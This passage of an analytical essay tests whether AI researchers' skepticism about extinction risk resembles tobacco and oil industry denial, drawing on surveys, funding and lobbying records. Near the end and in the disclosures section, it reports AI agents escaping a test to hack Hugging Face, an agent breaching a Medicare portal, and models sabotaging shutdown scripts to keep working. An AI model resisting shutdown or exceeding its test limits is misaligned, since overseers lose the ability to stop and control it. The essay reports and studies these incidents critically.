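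Financial interests do not reliably predict which side someone takes, either. Alexander points out that LeCun, who is not worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* was written by Richards, a university professor, Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and colleagues. On the other side, the heads of several AI companies say they fear their own products.

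In Russell's defence, motives matter to readers who cannot judge the technical arguments and must decide whom to trust. Juries hear about a witness's interests for the same reason. That justifies caution about what researchers say about their own field, but not the conclusion that they are wrong. The same caution applies to a researcher whose fame rests partly on his warnings.

### Measured harm and forecast harm

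A serious objection to the tobacco comparison is that a company can only conceal evidence that exists. The cigarette companies disputed findings about people who were already ill, whereas a researcher who said in 2019 that nobody would lose control of an advanced AI was contradicting a prediction.

Some skeptics go further and say the predictions are too weak for rejecting them to count as denial. Pinker told Russell that if a tiny chance of extinction justifies any amount of worry, people ought to prepare for "toxic killer gerbils". He has since dismissed numerical estimates of doom as "moods with decimal points", as quoted in a satirical essay, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026). Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the AI safety community has no standard argument or single text for a critic to answer. They published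 it on the website of Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

Russell had a good reply about the gerbils. He said that if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding them, somebody should ask whether that was wise before dismissing the concern. He does not need a precise probability to make this argument. Engineers study how a reactor might melt down before any reactor of that design has done so, and nobody accuses them of fantasy.

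The objection also works less well against the comparison with fossil fuels. When scientists first warned of global warming, most of the damage still lay ahead, so a skeptic could have said, correctly, that the harm was only a forecast. Russell told Pinker that people had pointed out the risk of warming a hundred years earlier and nobody had taken them seriously. But climate scientists could calculate the effect of carbon dioxide from known physics, while nobody has an equally reliable theory of what a superintelligent machine would do. In 2019 it was fair to call a confident skeptic complacent, but an accusation of concealment would have needed much more evidence.

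### Critics who put present harms first

Many people who reject talk of extinction are harsher about AI companies than Russell was in 2019. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to overlook data centers and AI weapons while executives grow rich. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks AI is already doing harm, and that constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made things worse. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he criticized a television interview with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Marcus still defended Coxon against what he called attempts at character assassination.

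Comparing these critics with the oil industry would be perverse, because they want governments to restrain AI companies and have no technology to protect. Russell's account of tribalism does not describe them.

The critics can be right about present harms and still be wrong about extinction. Changing the subject from a future danger to a present one has the form of whataboutery, even when the present danger is real. A government can regulate both, and some rules would help with both, such as making companies prove that a system is safe before they sell it. So the critics need to show that worry about extinction takes attention or money away from present harms, which Dihal and Marcus mostly just assert.

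### Fear as a sales pitch

Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making in Europe, thinks AI companies have reversed the tobacco strategy, because their executives draw attention to an enormous future harm instead of casting doubt on a present one. He writes that even the nuclear industry always played down the likelihood or scale of a catastrophe.

His evidence begins with official documents from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021, which did not include the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. At the time, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination and deepfakes. By September Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, was repeating the companies' warning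 about extinction and, moments later, praising voluntary rules that the companies had designed. A few months after that, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

The order of events suggests, but does not establish, that the warnings caused the retreat. Someone who believed AI might end civilization would have reason to want stricter rules, and von der Leyen could have favoured lighter ones to help European business. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that the executives planned the strategy at a secret meeting. He thinks they more likely noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

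Mulgan (2026), in *The AI distraction playbook*, argues that AI leaders have to say their technology will transform the world in order to raise capital, but the more people believe them, the less sense it makes to leave private companies in charge. Mulgan, a British writer on public policy, says the companies get around this by funding university ethics centres and work on the safety of their models, nearly always as an alternative to legislation. The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx (2026) gives a simpler explanation in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, arguing that tales of rogue machines win press coverage and impress investors.

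The science writer Philip Ball thinks the technology industry's story about itself matters more than any plan behind it. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026), he writes that the technology giants have cultivated a myth of "super-smart men" whose inventions nobody else can understand. As a result, journalists treated Coxon as an authority on extinction because he had worked on the product. Ball thinks the industry has promoted the myth so successfully that its leaders now seem to believe it.

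Alexander replied a week later that the stories about a corporate plot are "clearly false". He describes three versions, in which companies raise fears about AI to advertise the power of their products, to distract people from present harms, or to bring about regulation that only a few large firms could survive. Besides the survey of mostly academic researchers, he cites people who gave something up to speak. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticize it.

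Alexander also cites records from before 2023. In October 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, took part in a recorded debate about the dangers of superintelligence. He had no job in the technology industry at the time. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told a podcast that he feared an arms race between companies and hoped they could cooperate. Nobody could therefore have invented these fears in 2023 to weaken the AI Act. Alexander adds that such plots would be "incredibly dumb", and warnings that invite governments to ban a product are certainly a strange way to advertise it.

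This refutes the claim that the warnings are insincere. It is a much weaker answer to Ball and Karpf, who both accept that people in the industry believe what they say, and to Mulgan, who objects to what companies offer in place of laws. A sincere warning can still be good for business. The outside researchers in Alexander's survey are a better answer to Ball because they had no product to glamorize, though they too work in the field whose authority he questions.

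Even in Kayser-Bril's account, companies still use the tobacco strategy. In a March 2026 trial over whether social media companies had designed addictive products, experts from Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies. The same industry can call for more research on a harm it is in court over while speaking freely about a possible future harm.

After Coxon resigned, a social media campaign portrayed people who warn about AI as paid agents of a "psyop", or psychological operation, possibly run for large technology companies. Johnston (2026) writes in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups did much to spread this story because they want AI left unregulated. Johnston concedes that well-funded groups are promoting the warnings too.

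## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The tobacco and oil companies paid for campaigns to dispute findings that experts had come to accept, even though their own scientists had told them much the same thing. Whether the AI industry resembles them depends on what AI researchers believe, what the companies have kept to themselves and what they pay for. Russell's milder charge, that his colleagues gave bad reasons for not worrying, depends more on whether those reasons have proved sound.

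### What AI researchers believe

In 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments, called human influence on warming "unequivocal". No comparable body has reached a conclusion this firm about superintelligence. The best evidence of what AI researchers think comes from surveys.

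In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI journals and conferences in the previous year (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They had invited about 20,000, and 15 percent took part. Each respondent received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

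| What the question asked for | Respondents | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probability that future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The probability that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The probability that future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could destroy humanity, so the second answer should be no higher than the first, but its median was twice as high. The wording may have reminded people of a danger they had overlooked, or the numbers may be rough guesses. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents have no special skill at forecasting. Still, between 41 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, put the risk at 10 percent or more.

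Grace and colleagues also asked respondents about Russell's own argument, summarizing a version he published in 2014 about machines that follow their instructions too literally. About 54 percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now, which is close to Ng's position.

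On another question, 55 percent of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. This is the survey's closest match to the defensiveness Russell describes. The respondents could also be right, since many people get their ideas about AI from films, and a researcher can hold this view while taking Russell's problem seriously.

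Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey questions and declined to answer them. He argues that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an extinction threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024 to name, in their own words, the one thing about AI that worried them most. Only 3 percent named existential risk, and another 4 percent named alignment and control. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation each came up more often.

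The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry most about fake videos before the next election. O'Donovan and colleagues measured which concerns researchers put first, and those who ranked extinction low may still consider it a real risk.

Katja Grace, who leads the earlier survey, answers the charge of bias in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She writes that the invitation did not mention risk, and that 95 percent of the people who began the survey finished it. The median was also 5 percent among respondents who had given the subject little or no thought. That is good evidence that worried researchers did not dominate the survey, but it is also a reason to give the figure less weight as expert opinion, because some of these experts had barely considered the question.

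Ignorance may explain some of what Russell took for denial. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that only 21 percent of the AI experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that a machine with almost any goal has reason to protect itself and gather resources. Russell's argument about the off switch is an example. Yet 78 percent agreed that AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

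The AI industry reverses the pattern in tobacco, where outside doctors raised the alarm and people on the companies' payroll resisted it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than the researchers at the leading companies. The company researchers see the newest systems first, but they also have more reason to believe that what they are building is powerful.

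Opinion seems to have moved further since then. In 2023, 35 percent of Grace's respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38 percent said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

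A skeptic who called the risk small in 2019 was therefore not contradicting an agreed finding, though one who said that no serious researcher worried about it was wrong. But the lack of a consensus doesn't excuse the companies. The cigarette executives began their campaign ten years before the Surgeon General's report, when they already had good reason to fear what he would conclude.

### What the companies knew and disclosed

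The cigarette companies' private papers contradicted their public statements. In 1963 the general counsel of Brown & Williamson wrote in an internal memo that nicotine was addictive. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson's, told Congress under oath that they believed it was not. James Black, a senior Exxon scientist, told the company's managers in 1977 that burning fossil fuels was probably changing the climate. Exxon later spent years publicly stressing the uncertainty.

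The heads of the leading AI companies have said in public roughly what Russell says they believe in private. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined Russell in signing a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority". The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published it.

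That sentence makes it hard to accuse the signatories of denying the danger, but it is weaker evidence that they are open about it. It reveals nothing that a company found in its own tests, so an executive could sign it and still withhold an awkward result. It also does not explain how extinction might happen or commit anyone to anything.

Their employees have been more specific. In July 2026, 1,171 people at the leading AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that there was a "real risk" of AI advancing beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was among them. Cigarette company employees published nothing like this in the 1950s.

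Critics often attack AI companies for what they do openly. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (November 2026) accused Anthropic of rushing towards AI that can build better AI. This accusation doesn't depend on the company hiding anything, so it is much closer to Russell's recent complaints than to the case against tobacco.

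The disclosures about particular incidents are more mixed. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, they left an unusually full record. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, writes that the agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages about what they were doing and often spelled out their reasoning. This allowed outsiders such as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to analyse their behaviour in detail.

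In another case, the Australian government waited longer for information. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The three-month delay in telling the victim is a serious failure, but it would be comparable to the tobacco industry's concealment only if OpenAI had known about the breach and chosen to keep it quiet. The delay alone does not prove that.

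AI companies still decide most of what the public hears about their internal tests. The tobacco industry's internal papers became public through leaks and lawsuits, decades after executives wrote them. If an AI company were hiding something comparable today, outsiders would probably not know yet.

### Where the money goes

Sirota's articles about tobacco and technology draw on *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020). The paper describes four ways both industries use university funding: to buy a reputation for social responsibility, to influence events and decisions at universities, to steer the questions that individual scientists study, and to find academics whose views a company can use. It also traces the funding of computer science faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Russell's own university, Berkeley. The figures of 58 and 97 percent for AI ethics faculty come from this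 part of the study.

Those figures show that the companies had the means to influence their critics, but not that the money changed anyone's conclusions. One can infer little from a grant from Google about whether a professor doubts the danger of superintelligence. Moreover, cigarette makers funded research to cast doubt on a particular finding, but the Abdallas do not identify an equivalent finding about superintelligence that technology companies paid academics to dispute.

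People who worry about extinction also fund research. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that an organisation focused on existential risk ran Grace's survey. Grace replies that much of the money went to the respondents, at about $50 each, to bring in people who did not care about the subject. Both kinds of funding warrant the same caution.

Doubt can also become a political tool without anyone paying the doubters. Most skepticism about superintelligence looks like honest argument, but a company opposing a new law can quote Pinker or LeCun whether or not either cares about the law. This would be a cheaper form of manufactured doubt, since the company would only have to publicize arguments that already exist.

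The industry's election spending is easier to measure. Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums), supports rapid AI development with lighter regulation. WYSU (2026) reported that by June 2026 it had raised more than $75 million, some of it from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It ended that month with $31.5 million left after giving $20 million to two affiliated groups, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). A tracker by Citation Needed puts the whole network's spending at $37.6 million and lists a $12.5 million gift from the investor Marc Andreessen.

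The group says it supports candidates who favour a national framework for regulating AI, a phrase that NOTUS calls an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. The group's targets included Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote one of the first state AI safety laws and then ran for Congress.

Supporters of AI regulation also have industry money, whereas no cigarette maker in the 1950s was paying to elect people who would regulate cigarettes. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which wants stronger oversight of AI, as reported in Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). Political groups tied to Public First had spent $16.6 million on congressional races by June, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). The technology critic Molly White told the station that the fight "really mirrors the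 corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

Lobbying against a law is also different from disputing the evidence behind it. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) from AIPI, which polls Americans about AI, summarises the usual case against early rules, which is that they would sacrifice the benefits of AI and give ground to China. Donald Trump gives the same reason for refusing to slow down. In Russell's terms, these arguments are deflections rather than denials. The oil industry used similar ones, so the comparison with fossil fuels is strongest here.

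Build American AI, one part of the network, looks more like an old-fashioned front group. It does not have to name its donors, and it presents its campaign against stricter rules as a movement with broad public backing, according to Citation Needed. The public doesn't seem persuaded. In a poll described in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), 64 percent of Americans held that view, and about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

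### How two of the dismissals have fared

The claim that advanced AI is too far off to worry about has become much harder to defend. In 2022, Grace's respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. A year later, they said 2047. They also gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, but OpenAI's model solved one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem, within three.

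Forecasts over shorter periods have failed too. The median expert in a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute expected the best AI system to score 33 percent on a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030, about five years away. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower.

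The evaluation group METR estimates how long a task an AI system can complete half the time, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now manage up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how the report led many people to revise their forecasts, including Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030.

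These are mostly software tasks with checkable answers, and a machine that does them well may still fall far short of superintelligence. In a survey that O'Donovan and colleagues cite, 76 percent of 475 members of Dietterich's association thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Researchers have not always underestimated the pace of progress. In the 2025 journal version of their survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues note that the forecasts for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later since 2016.

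But Ng's advice to wait depended on the problem being remote, and it no longer is. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer says AI that designs better AI was an "abstract, futuristic idea" until recently. Companies are now starting to pursue it, he says, but nobody has a clear framework for thinking about how it would turn out. If working out such a framework takes decades, as Russell feared, the work should have begun when Ng was advising people to wait.

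The evidence on the other dismissal, that machines will not resist being switched off, is harder to interpret. In Grace's 2023 survey, 82 percent of respondents thought it likely that some AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Respondents rated "take actions to attain power" the least likely of the eleven traits listed. They accepted half of Russell's argument and doubted the other half, that a machine will seek control because control helps it finish the job.

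Experiments have since produced something like the behaviour he described. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems, gave models maths problems and warned them that the computer would soon shut down. Some of OpenAI's models sabotaged the shutdown script so that they could carry on, occasionally even when told to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then repeated the test and found that the sabotage stopped once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems.

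The second result partly supports Pinker and LeCun, since it suggests that the models were confused about their instructions and had no settled wish to survive. Russell's argument, which does not assume such a wish, is that a machine given a task will treat the off switch as an obstacle, and some of these models did. The agents that hacked Hugging Face also got around the limits of their test, though nobody had given them a desire for power. The unqualified claim that machines will not resist is therefore false. However, the experiments used systems that people could easily stop, and whether clear instructions would restrain a far more capable machine is still an open question.

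A bad prediction is poor evidence that the person who made it had bad motives. A researcher who thought in 2016 that superintelligence was generations away may have been protecting his life's work, or he may have made a reasonable guess based on the machines of the time. Russell told Fridman in 2018 that he expected superhuman AI to arrive later than the typical AI researcher expected, so if a forecast that now looks too slow were a sign of denial, he would be in denial too.
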